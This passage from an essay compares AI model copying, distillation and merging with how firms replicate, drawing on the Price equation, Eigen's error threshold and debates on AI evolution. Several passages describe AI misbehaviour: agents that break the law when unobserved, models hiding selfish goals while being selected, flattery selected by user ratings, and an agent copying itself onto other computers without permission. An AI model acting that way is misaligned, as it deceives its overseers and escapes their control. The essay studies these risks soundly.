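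This small amount of real data may not preserve rare items, because H depends mostly on common ones. An item that makes up one in 10,000 real samples has only about a 0.1 percent chance of appearing among any ten of them. Gilestro calculates that each generation needs 10,000 real samples to have even a 63 percent chance of including it. The amount of real data needed therefore depends on the rarest ability that the developer wants to keep.

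Gilestro also tested the idea on trained networks, which don't just copy frequencies. Networks that generated sequences gave some probability to items that weren't in their training data, and lost diversity more slowly than the formula predicts. A network that drew handwritten digits favoured its most common shapes and lost diversity faster. It began with 30 kinds of digit, counting different stroke thicknesses, and after 15 generations of training on its own drawings it produced one blurred shape. When about 10 percent of the training data was real, it kept all 30 kinds. These networks were small, and the simplest version of the theory leaves out the output filtering and testing that a company would normally do when distilling a large model.

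A model trained on another model's output can also inherit traits that nobody meant to pass on. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any output that wasn't just numbers and fine-tuned a second model on the rest. The second model then named owls as its favourite animal about 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on numbers from a model that gave harmful answers also made the resulting model more likely to give harmful answers, even after the researchers had filtered out numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

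The effect mostly disappeared when the two models had different origins. Cloud and colleagues explain this with a proof that, if teacher and student start from the same weights, a single small enough step of training on the teacher's output can't move the student further from the teacher, whatever that output is about. The numbers seem to carry a pattern that affects only closely related models. So developers who distil a model can lose rare abilities they wanted to keep and gain traits they can't see in the training data.

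### Fine-tuning and merging over generations

Fine-tuning can preserve old skills quite well if the new training data includes examples of them. In another of Gilestro's experiments, three lineages of a small language model each learned one new skill per generation for six generations. Each child started from what its parent had learned and trained on 300 examples of the new skill and 150 of older ones. In lineages that were free to avoid merging, accuracy on the first skill rose slightly, from 85 to 88 percent.

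Merging was riskier. Lineages that had to merge with another lineage in every generation ended at 27 percent accuracy across the six skills, while those that never merged reached 80 percent. Lineages that instead merged with their own ancestor from three generations earlier ended at 66 percent.

A single merge can work well. When Gilestro combined three specialists, each trained on a different type of easy task, the merged model beat the best of them by about six percentage points. On harder tasks, averaging the weights diluted what each specialist had learned, so the merged model only matched the best one, at 41 percent. Keeping the three models separate and sending each question to the right one raised the score to 50 percent.

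Merges failed badly when the parent models had learned different conventions for the same kind of question, for example if one answered a two-way choice with "yes" or "no" and the other with "1" or "2". Training two models for longer on different tasks did not cause this damage. But conflicting conventions don't fully explain why repeated merging failed, because lineages in which the conflict appeared only in the last two generations had begun to collapse before then.

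### What surrounds the file

A company installing an existing model in a new data centre can diagnose problems more easily than a firm opening a second factory, because it can use a checksum to rule out the weights as the cause. When a second restaurant has problems, the owner has to consider the cooks as well as the ovens. The AI company still has to match the hardware and software that run the model, as Intel matched the pipes in its factories.

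Finding a difference in a model's surroundings can be slow even when the original is available. Anthropic needed more than a week to find the bug that deleted Claude's reasoning. The faulty change had passed human and automated reviews, and two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce inside the company. Many staff were also using a different version of Claude Code from the public. Anthropic has since promised that more staff will use the public version and that it will run a broad set of tests on every change to the program's standing instructions, which is a little like Intel's change control.

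Anthropic could remove one source of differences by running Claude on a single kind of chip. InfoQ reports that Philipp Schmid, an engineer at Google DeepMind, wondered after the 2025 faults whether the flexibility of using three kinds was worth the slower development and the effect on customers. But a company short of computing power may have to use whatever chips it can get and test each kind against the others.

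## What does exact copying change for selection?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, argued in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007) that firms hardly evolve, although people often say they do. He accepted that markets select firms, since incompetent ones go bankrupt and the survivors are better on average. But he thought a firm passes on too little of what made it succeed for these gains to build up over generations.

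Much of a company's character comes from its senior people, who can't be copied into a division it spins off. Yudkowsky compares firms with stars. If an accident makes one star burn longer than others, we are more likely to see it, but later stars don't inherit whatever made it last. Organisms do inherit their advantages, because they copy DNA with only about one error per 100 million letters per generation. In Yudkowsky's example, a gene that gives a 3 percent advantage takes 768 generations to spread, and only then can another gene that depends on it start to spread.

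Firms nevertheless have complicated routines. Yudkowsky's explanation is that people design them, and that bankruptcy adds only a little information about which designs work. A test that eliminates half of all firms can settle at most one yes-or-no question. If each of the 335 steps in the Mail Boxes Etc. plan were a yes-or-no question, selection alone would need at least 335 such tests in a row to settle them all.

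In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the essayist Gwern Branwen argues that if firms evolved, the descendants of one very efficient company from 50 years ago would by now have taken over every industry, and then lost out to even more efficient offspring of their own. In reality, large gaps in efficiency persist, and big companies often grow sluggish until an outsider overtakes them. Gwern concludes that firms vary and undergo selection but can't replicate.

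Gwern also claims that, apart from new technology, the average firm is hardly more efficient than it was 50 years ago. The essay gives no figures for this, and technology is hard to separate from organisation. For example, when CVS moved its insurance check to the start of the process, it changed a routine and a computer program at the same time.

### Selection and transmission

The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, shows how much selection achieves when copies are imperfect. It splits the change in a trait's average from one generation to the next into two parts:

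change in average = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × Δz) / w̄

Here z is a site's score on the trait, w is the number of daughter sites it founds, and w̄ is the average of w. Δz is the average difference in score between a site's daughters and the site, and E means the average over all parent sites. The first term, selection, contains the covariance of w and z, which is positive if sites with higher scores tend to found more daughters. The second term, transmission, measures what copying adds to the score or loses from it.

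Suppose one site scores 0.9 and founds three daughters, while another scores 0.5 and founds one. The parents' average score is 0.7, and they found two daughters each on average. The covariance is

[(3 − 2) × (0.9 − 0.7) + (1 − 2) × (0.5 − 0.7)] / 2 = 0.2

and dividing it by 2 gives a selection term of 0.1. The daughters' average then depends on how well the sites copy:

| Copying | Daughters' scores | Selection term | Transmission term | New average |
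|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 | +0.1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Regresses halfway to the average | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.6 | +0.1 | −0.05 | 0.75 |
| Loses 0.1 in every copy | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.4 | +0.1 | −0.1 | 0.7 |

In the last row, the better site founds three times as many daughters as the other, but copying losses cancel the whole gain. Exact copying avoids those losses, but it can't raise the average when the parents have the same score. If both score 0.9, the covariance is zero and the average stays at 0.9, however many daughters each founds.

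The table includes only the daughter sites. A firm usually keeps its old sites open too, and with exact copying the average over all six sites would be about 0.77 instead of 0.8. This is why Yudkowsky says that selection can't achieve much unless newcomers regularly make up a large part of the population.

Accurate copying matters even more over many generations. Suppose new differences keep appearing, so that each round of selection raises the average by another 0.1 before copying. With exact copying, ten rounds raise the average by 1. If each copy instead falls halfway back to the original average, the total gain is 0.05 after one round and 0.075 after two, and it never exceeds 0.1.

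This helps to explain why Hendrycks and Yudkowsky only appear to disagree. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, correctly points out that the Price equation requires only some similarity between generations, not exact copying. Even the halfway case produces some change. Yudkowsky's claim is about building something complicated, which requires gains to accumulate.

### Eigen's error threshold

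In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out how accurately a molecule must copy itself if its own faulty copies are not to crowd it out. Let Q be the chance that a copy is perfect, and let σ be the number of copies the original makes for every one that a faulty version makes. The original persists only if

σ × Q > 1

because otherwise it produces perfect copies more slowly than the faulty versions multiply.

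At 99 percent accuracy per step, a 335-step plan has about a 3.45 percent chance of coming through intact, so σ must be more than 1/0.0345, or about 29. A perfect outlet would have to found 29 new outlets for every one that a flawed outlet founded. With a smaller advantage, perfect outlets would eventually disappear, even though they were the best. With a 40-fold advantage they would survive, but as only about 1 percent of all outlets:

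share of perfect copies = (σ × Q − 1) / (σ − 1) = 0.38 / 39 ≈ 0.01

For a file of weights that has passed a checksum, Q is practically 1, so any advantage at all is enough.

Real routines fit this model poorly. In its simplest form, a copy with one mistake loses the original's whole advantage, but outlets that lacked a required product sold only about 5.5 percent less on average. If just 50 of the 335 steps affected results, the necessary advantage would fall from 29-fold to about 1.7-fold. Firms also repair mistakes, and if inspectors fixed nine out of ten, a 1.4-fold advantage would be enough even if every step mattered.

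Eigen's molecules also make copies of copies, so errors accumulate. A chain can keep its first outlet open and copy each new one from it, or from the same written plan, so its thousandth outlet needn't have more errors than its second. The error threshold applies better to lineages that lose their original, such as a routine passed from old staff to new for decades, or a series of models that each learn only from the previous one's output.

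### How well does this describe real firms?

The American plant survey shows roughly how much plants of the same firm have in common. Differences between firms accounted for 58 percent of the real variation in management scores, so the scores of two plants in the same firm had a correlation of about 0.58, close to the halfway case. Some of this resemblance arises because the plants make similar products.

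Chains also spread. The Cheesecake Factory more than tripled its number of restaurants in 15 years, and Mail Boxes Etc. took its plan to more than 20 countries. Yudkowsky and Gwern could reply that a growing chain is still one firm. Its outlets share a head office and a brand, and they don't usually leave to found competing chains. But routines would still be multiplying inside the firm, so their argument is stronger for whole firms than for routines.

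Rivals imitate successful firms too. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay wrote that other corporations are likely to copy a good idea without anything like biological reproduction. Another replied that few American manufacturers had adopted statistical quality control, although W. Edwards Deming and others had promoted it from the 1930s to the 1980s. Imitation can be slow, and Rivkin's simulations suggest that a copied practice may work less well without the other practices that support it.

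People also redesign firms on purpose, which can make the transmission term in the Price equation positive. Suppose the owner in the example copies both sites exactly and then makes one improvement that raises each daughter's score by 0.1. The average rises from 0.7 to 0.9, half through selection and half through design. If the two parents had been identical, all of the change would have come from design. Firms can therefore improve quickly even if they barely evolve, which is another reason to doubt Gwern's claim that they have hardly improved.

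### Firms staffed by AI

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel extended Gwern's argument in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025). He imagines companies in which every worker and manager is an AI system that can do almost anything a human can. Such a company could copy its best engineer with skills, judgement and tacit knowledge intact. It could also copy a whole team that worked well together and use it as the template for a new organisation. Patel was only 25 percent sure that the essay roughly described how these firms would work.

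A company that copied every member of an AI team, along with their instructions and memories, would also copy the coordination between them. If such copying is possible, it removes the main obstacle to copying routines that Nelson and Winter described.

A copied team may still get different results. TSMC had to find new suppliers and wait longer for building permits in Arizona, and an AI company that opened a factory there would have the same trouble. Success also depends on luck. Suppose half of the best team's lead over the average came from skill and half from a market that happened to be growing. Exact copies of that team in ordinary markets would keep only half the lead.

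Copying one team a thousand times also leaves selection with no differences to act on. Dwarkesh Patel suggests that a company might make its departments compete and give more money and computing power to those that performed best. This would work only if the departments differed, so the company would have to keep some that looked second best or continually create new kinds.

Patel doesn't think one company would necessarily take over the economy. Gwern argued that planning inside a firm is fast but can become detached from real conditions, and that profit and loss provide accurate feedback, though slowly. A company with no competitors would lose much of that feedback. Patel also expects owners to have more trouble controlling such a firm, because its AI managers would know everything about it while its shareholders would still know little.

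### Where would the variation come from?

In biology, copying errors are a major source of new variants. The Foresight Institute, a technology think tank, had proposed encrypting the instructions of tiny self-copying machines so that one wrong bit would scramble everything. Yudkowsky argued that the surviving machines would then be practically identical, leaving natural selection almost nothing to act on. AI companies don't need such encryption, because they can discard any copy of a model that fails its checksum.

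New variants of AI models come mostly from deliberate changes. Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, treats a whole trained model as the organism. Fine-tuning, distillation and training a successor count as reproduction, while new designs, different training data and training on human feedback count as mutation. The small weight adjustments during a single training run count as the organism's development, not as evolution.

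These mutations aren't random, because engineers look at what a model gets wrong and try to fix it. A descendant can also inherit what its parent learned. Gilestro notes that Lamarck proposed this kind of inheritance for living things and biologists rejected it, but copying a weights file makes it trivial. AI researcher Luc Steels called the potential speed of such evolution "deeply alarming", according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research in Hungary.

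Dalla Riva tested selection on very small language models that learned to predict computer code in which every opening bracket needs a closing one. Each model inherited one number from its parent, the share of its training code that still had its brackets. Dalla Riva scored each model on how much better it predicted correct code than code with shuffled brackets, and higher-scoring models left more descendants. Over 25 generations, the average share rose from 0.47 to 0.89.

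Selection worked here without anyone telling the models what a balanced bracket was. But the models inherited a setting in a recipe rather than weights, and the test stayed the same throughout. The theory assumes, among other things, that the environment is fairly stable and that a model's success doesn't depend much on which other models exist. Dalla Riva says that the theory's assumptions are more plausible in small laboratory populations than in the commercial market. The best model available in spring may lose most of its users by autumn because a competitor has released a better one, even though the first works exactly as before.

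Gilestro's experiment suggests that selection may add little when lineages have much the same training. Three lineages learned the same six skills in different orders, and in one version the weakest restarted from a copy of the strongest after each generation. This raised average accuracy early on, but among lineages that never merged, final accuracy was 80.4 percent with selection and 79.6 percent without it. By then every lineage had been trained on all six skills, so there were probably few differences left to select between.

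### Is it natural selection or breeding?

Hendrycks argues that competition will favour selfish AI systems, meaning ones that behave in ways that help them spread at others' expense, whether or not they intend to. For example, an AI agent that is allowed to break the law when it won't get caught has more options than one that must never break it. Companies that use the first kind of agent may do better, and other companies will copy them. Hendrycks thinks this could happen even if most developers wanted safe systems.

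Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), agree that AI development can meet the minimum conditions for natural selection. But dog breeding meets them too, and it has produced many obedient, gentle animals because breeders stop aggressive dogs from reproducing. In their view, what matters is who controls reproduction. When they wrote, people decided which models to train, release and abandon, so Boudry and Friederich called AI domesticated. They add that domesticated AI could still be dangerous, since some breeders want vicious dogs and an army may want deadly AI.

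A clever system might behave well only because it knew that people were choosing which models to keep. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system would hide selfish goals only if it already had them, so hiding them can't explain where they came from. That is a fair point about evolution, but it does little to reassure a company trying to choose a safe model, since training could produce selfish goals that nobody notices.

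Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI* (2026), similarly distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments without such control. They doubt that the comparison with domestic animals is reassuring. According to Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026), their main objection is that farmers choose traits such as fur colour or the taste of milk, which don't make an animal harder to control. Developers select AI for intelligence, and people control animals largely because people are more intelligent.

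Boudry answers that chess programs have become far better than any human at chess without becoming harder to control. This comparison is weak because, as Boudry and Friederich had themselves pointed out, a chess program has no knowledge of what it is or how it came to exist, and developers have strong incentives to build systems that have such knowledge.

The two sides also disagree about models whose weights anyone can download. Müller and colleagues say that with so many people copying and changing them, the result looks more like an ecosystem than a farm. Boudry says it looks like the work of many breeders with different tastes, as when thousands of medieval farmers developed their own crops. For now, Boudry's description seems closer, because developers on Hugging Face choose which model to adapt and what to change.

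But people can choose each model without choosing the overall direction. Darwin called it "unconscious selection" when people keep the animals they like best without trying to change the breed. Licences on Hugging Face became more permissive in much the same way, probably without anyone planning it. Similarly, if users prefer chatbots that agree with them, developers who follow user ratings may select for flattery. Hendrycks argues that merely appearing useful can help a product spread. Breeders can select only for what they notice, so a harmful trait could spread even under human control if it looked helpful or stayed hidden.

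Sharing ideas makes it harder still to say how much selection contributes. When one laboratory invents a better training method, others can adopt it without copying the laboratory's models. Boudry and Friederich think natural selection loses much of its power when lineages mix this much. Dalla Riva thinks sharing and deliberate design can lead models to the same result faster. These views are compatible because, if every company adopts the same improvement, average performance rises, but the rise appears in the transmission term of the Price equation instead of the selection term.

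AI systems could also take over the breeding. The Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental program, picks a coding agent from its archive, uses a language model to write a new version, and tests it. Müller and colleagues see this as a step towards an ecosystem, while Boudry calls it breeding because people chose the tests. Boudry and Friederich expect that even an AI system that controlled its own development would plan its changes instead of leaving them to blind selection. Planned changes would still be unsafe if the system's goals were unsafe.

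All of these writers agree that AI systems that copied themselves freely without human supervision would be dangerous, but they disagree about how close that is. Boudry says that warnings of it happening soon are overblown. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answer that uncertainty is no reason to delay precautions. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, say that regulators need a measurable way to tell when a system has become too evolvable. Without one, both sides can claim that the Darwin Gödel Machine supports them.

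### One round can be enough

Selection among exact copies can matter without cumulative evolution. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay gave the example of self-copying machines with a circuit that eventually makes them stop. If the circuit failed in one machine and its descendants inherited the fault, they could keep multiplying after the others had stopped, without evolving anything new. If they doubled every day, one machine would become more than a million in 20 days.

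Something similar could happen with AI agents. Suppose a company runs many variants and one of them can copy itself onto other computers without permission. That variant could soon outnumber the rest, even if all its copies stayed identical. A checksum would not prevent this, because it only detects damaged copies, and these unauthorised copies would be intact.

Copying weights can also make a single round of selection more effective. In the earlier example, the better site had three daughter sites and the worse one had one. A company that copies weights can instead drop the worse model and use the better one everywhere, which raises the average from 0.7 to 0.9 in one step. A restaurant owner can't do this as easily, because each new kitchen needs staff, equipment and months of training.

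The more versions a company tries, the more it can gain. If their quality follows a bell curve, the best of ten will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 about 2.5. Exact copying then gives every user the full benefit of the best version. But the highest test score is partly due to luck. If half of the variation in scores is noise, the top-scoring version's true lead over the average will be only about half its measured lead.

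### Identical copies share their faults

When a company uses one model everywhere, it also copies any fault its tests missed. Suppose a certain kind of request has a 1 percent chance of revealing a serious fault. Among 1,000 branches with independent faults, about ten will typically mishandle the request. With 1,000 identical copies, there is a 99 percent chance that all handle it well and a 1 percent chance that all fail. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but a firm can survive ten failed branches more easily than a thousand.

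Copies of one model can still give different answers because of rounding or random settings, so they won't make every mistake together. But even different models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models in Meta's Llama family both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97 percent of the time. For a Google model and one from the company Writer, which had no publicly reported connection, the figure was more than 99 percent. More accurate models also tended to make more similar errors.

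*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for typical human forecasters. This matters because averaging several forecasts removes only the errors they don't share. If n forecasters are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of r, the error variance of their average, as a fraction of one forecaster's, is

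r + (1 − r) / n

Averaging the three models' forecasts removes only about 15 percent of the error variance. Averaging forecasts from three people whose errors had a correlation of 0.2 would remove 53 percent, and averaging three exact copies that always gave the same forecast would remove none.

The comparison with people may exaggerate the difference. A surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, which raises the correlation between their errors even if they reasoned independently. The human figures also come from separate research that may have measured errors differently. GPT-4o is an old model, but if more accurate models do make more similar errors, newer ones won't necessarily disagree more.

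Hendrycks called it an iron law that a group of AI systems is more accurate than a single one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found an exception when it tested 15 models on that country's law. The majority answer was right 84.3 percent of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5 percent. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 percent of the questions, but when models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

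If the models had made independent mistakes, voting would have worked very well. Fifteen such models, each right 80 percent of the time, would produce a correct majority more than 99 percent of the time. Weak models in the group may have lowered the vote's accuracy, and a few of the shared errors could be mistakes in the official answers, but neither is likely to explain the whole gap.

Imperfect copying gives a chain of photocopy shops some protection, because its branches don't all have the same weaknesses. But every branch that follows the same plan will still suffer if customers stop wanting photocopies. An AI company can get similar protection by running several different models, though probably less than you would expect from how many it runs.

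Exact copies are easier to repair, however. Once engineers find and correct a fault in a model, they can send the same corrected file to every data centre. A chain whose thousand branches each copied a routine carelessly may have a thousand different problems to find. Until the correction is ready, the AI company can switch back to an earlier version of the model, unless that version has the same fault.
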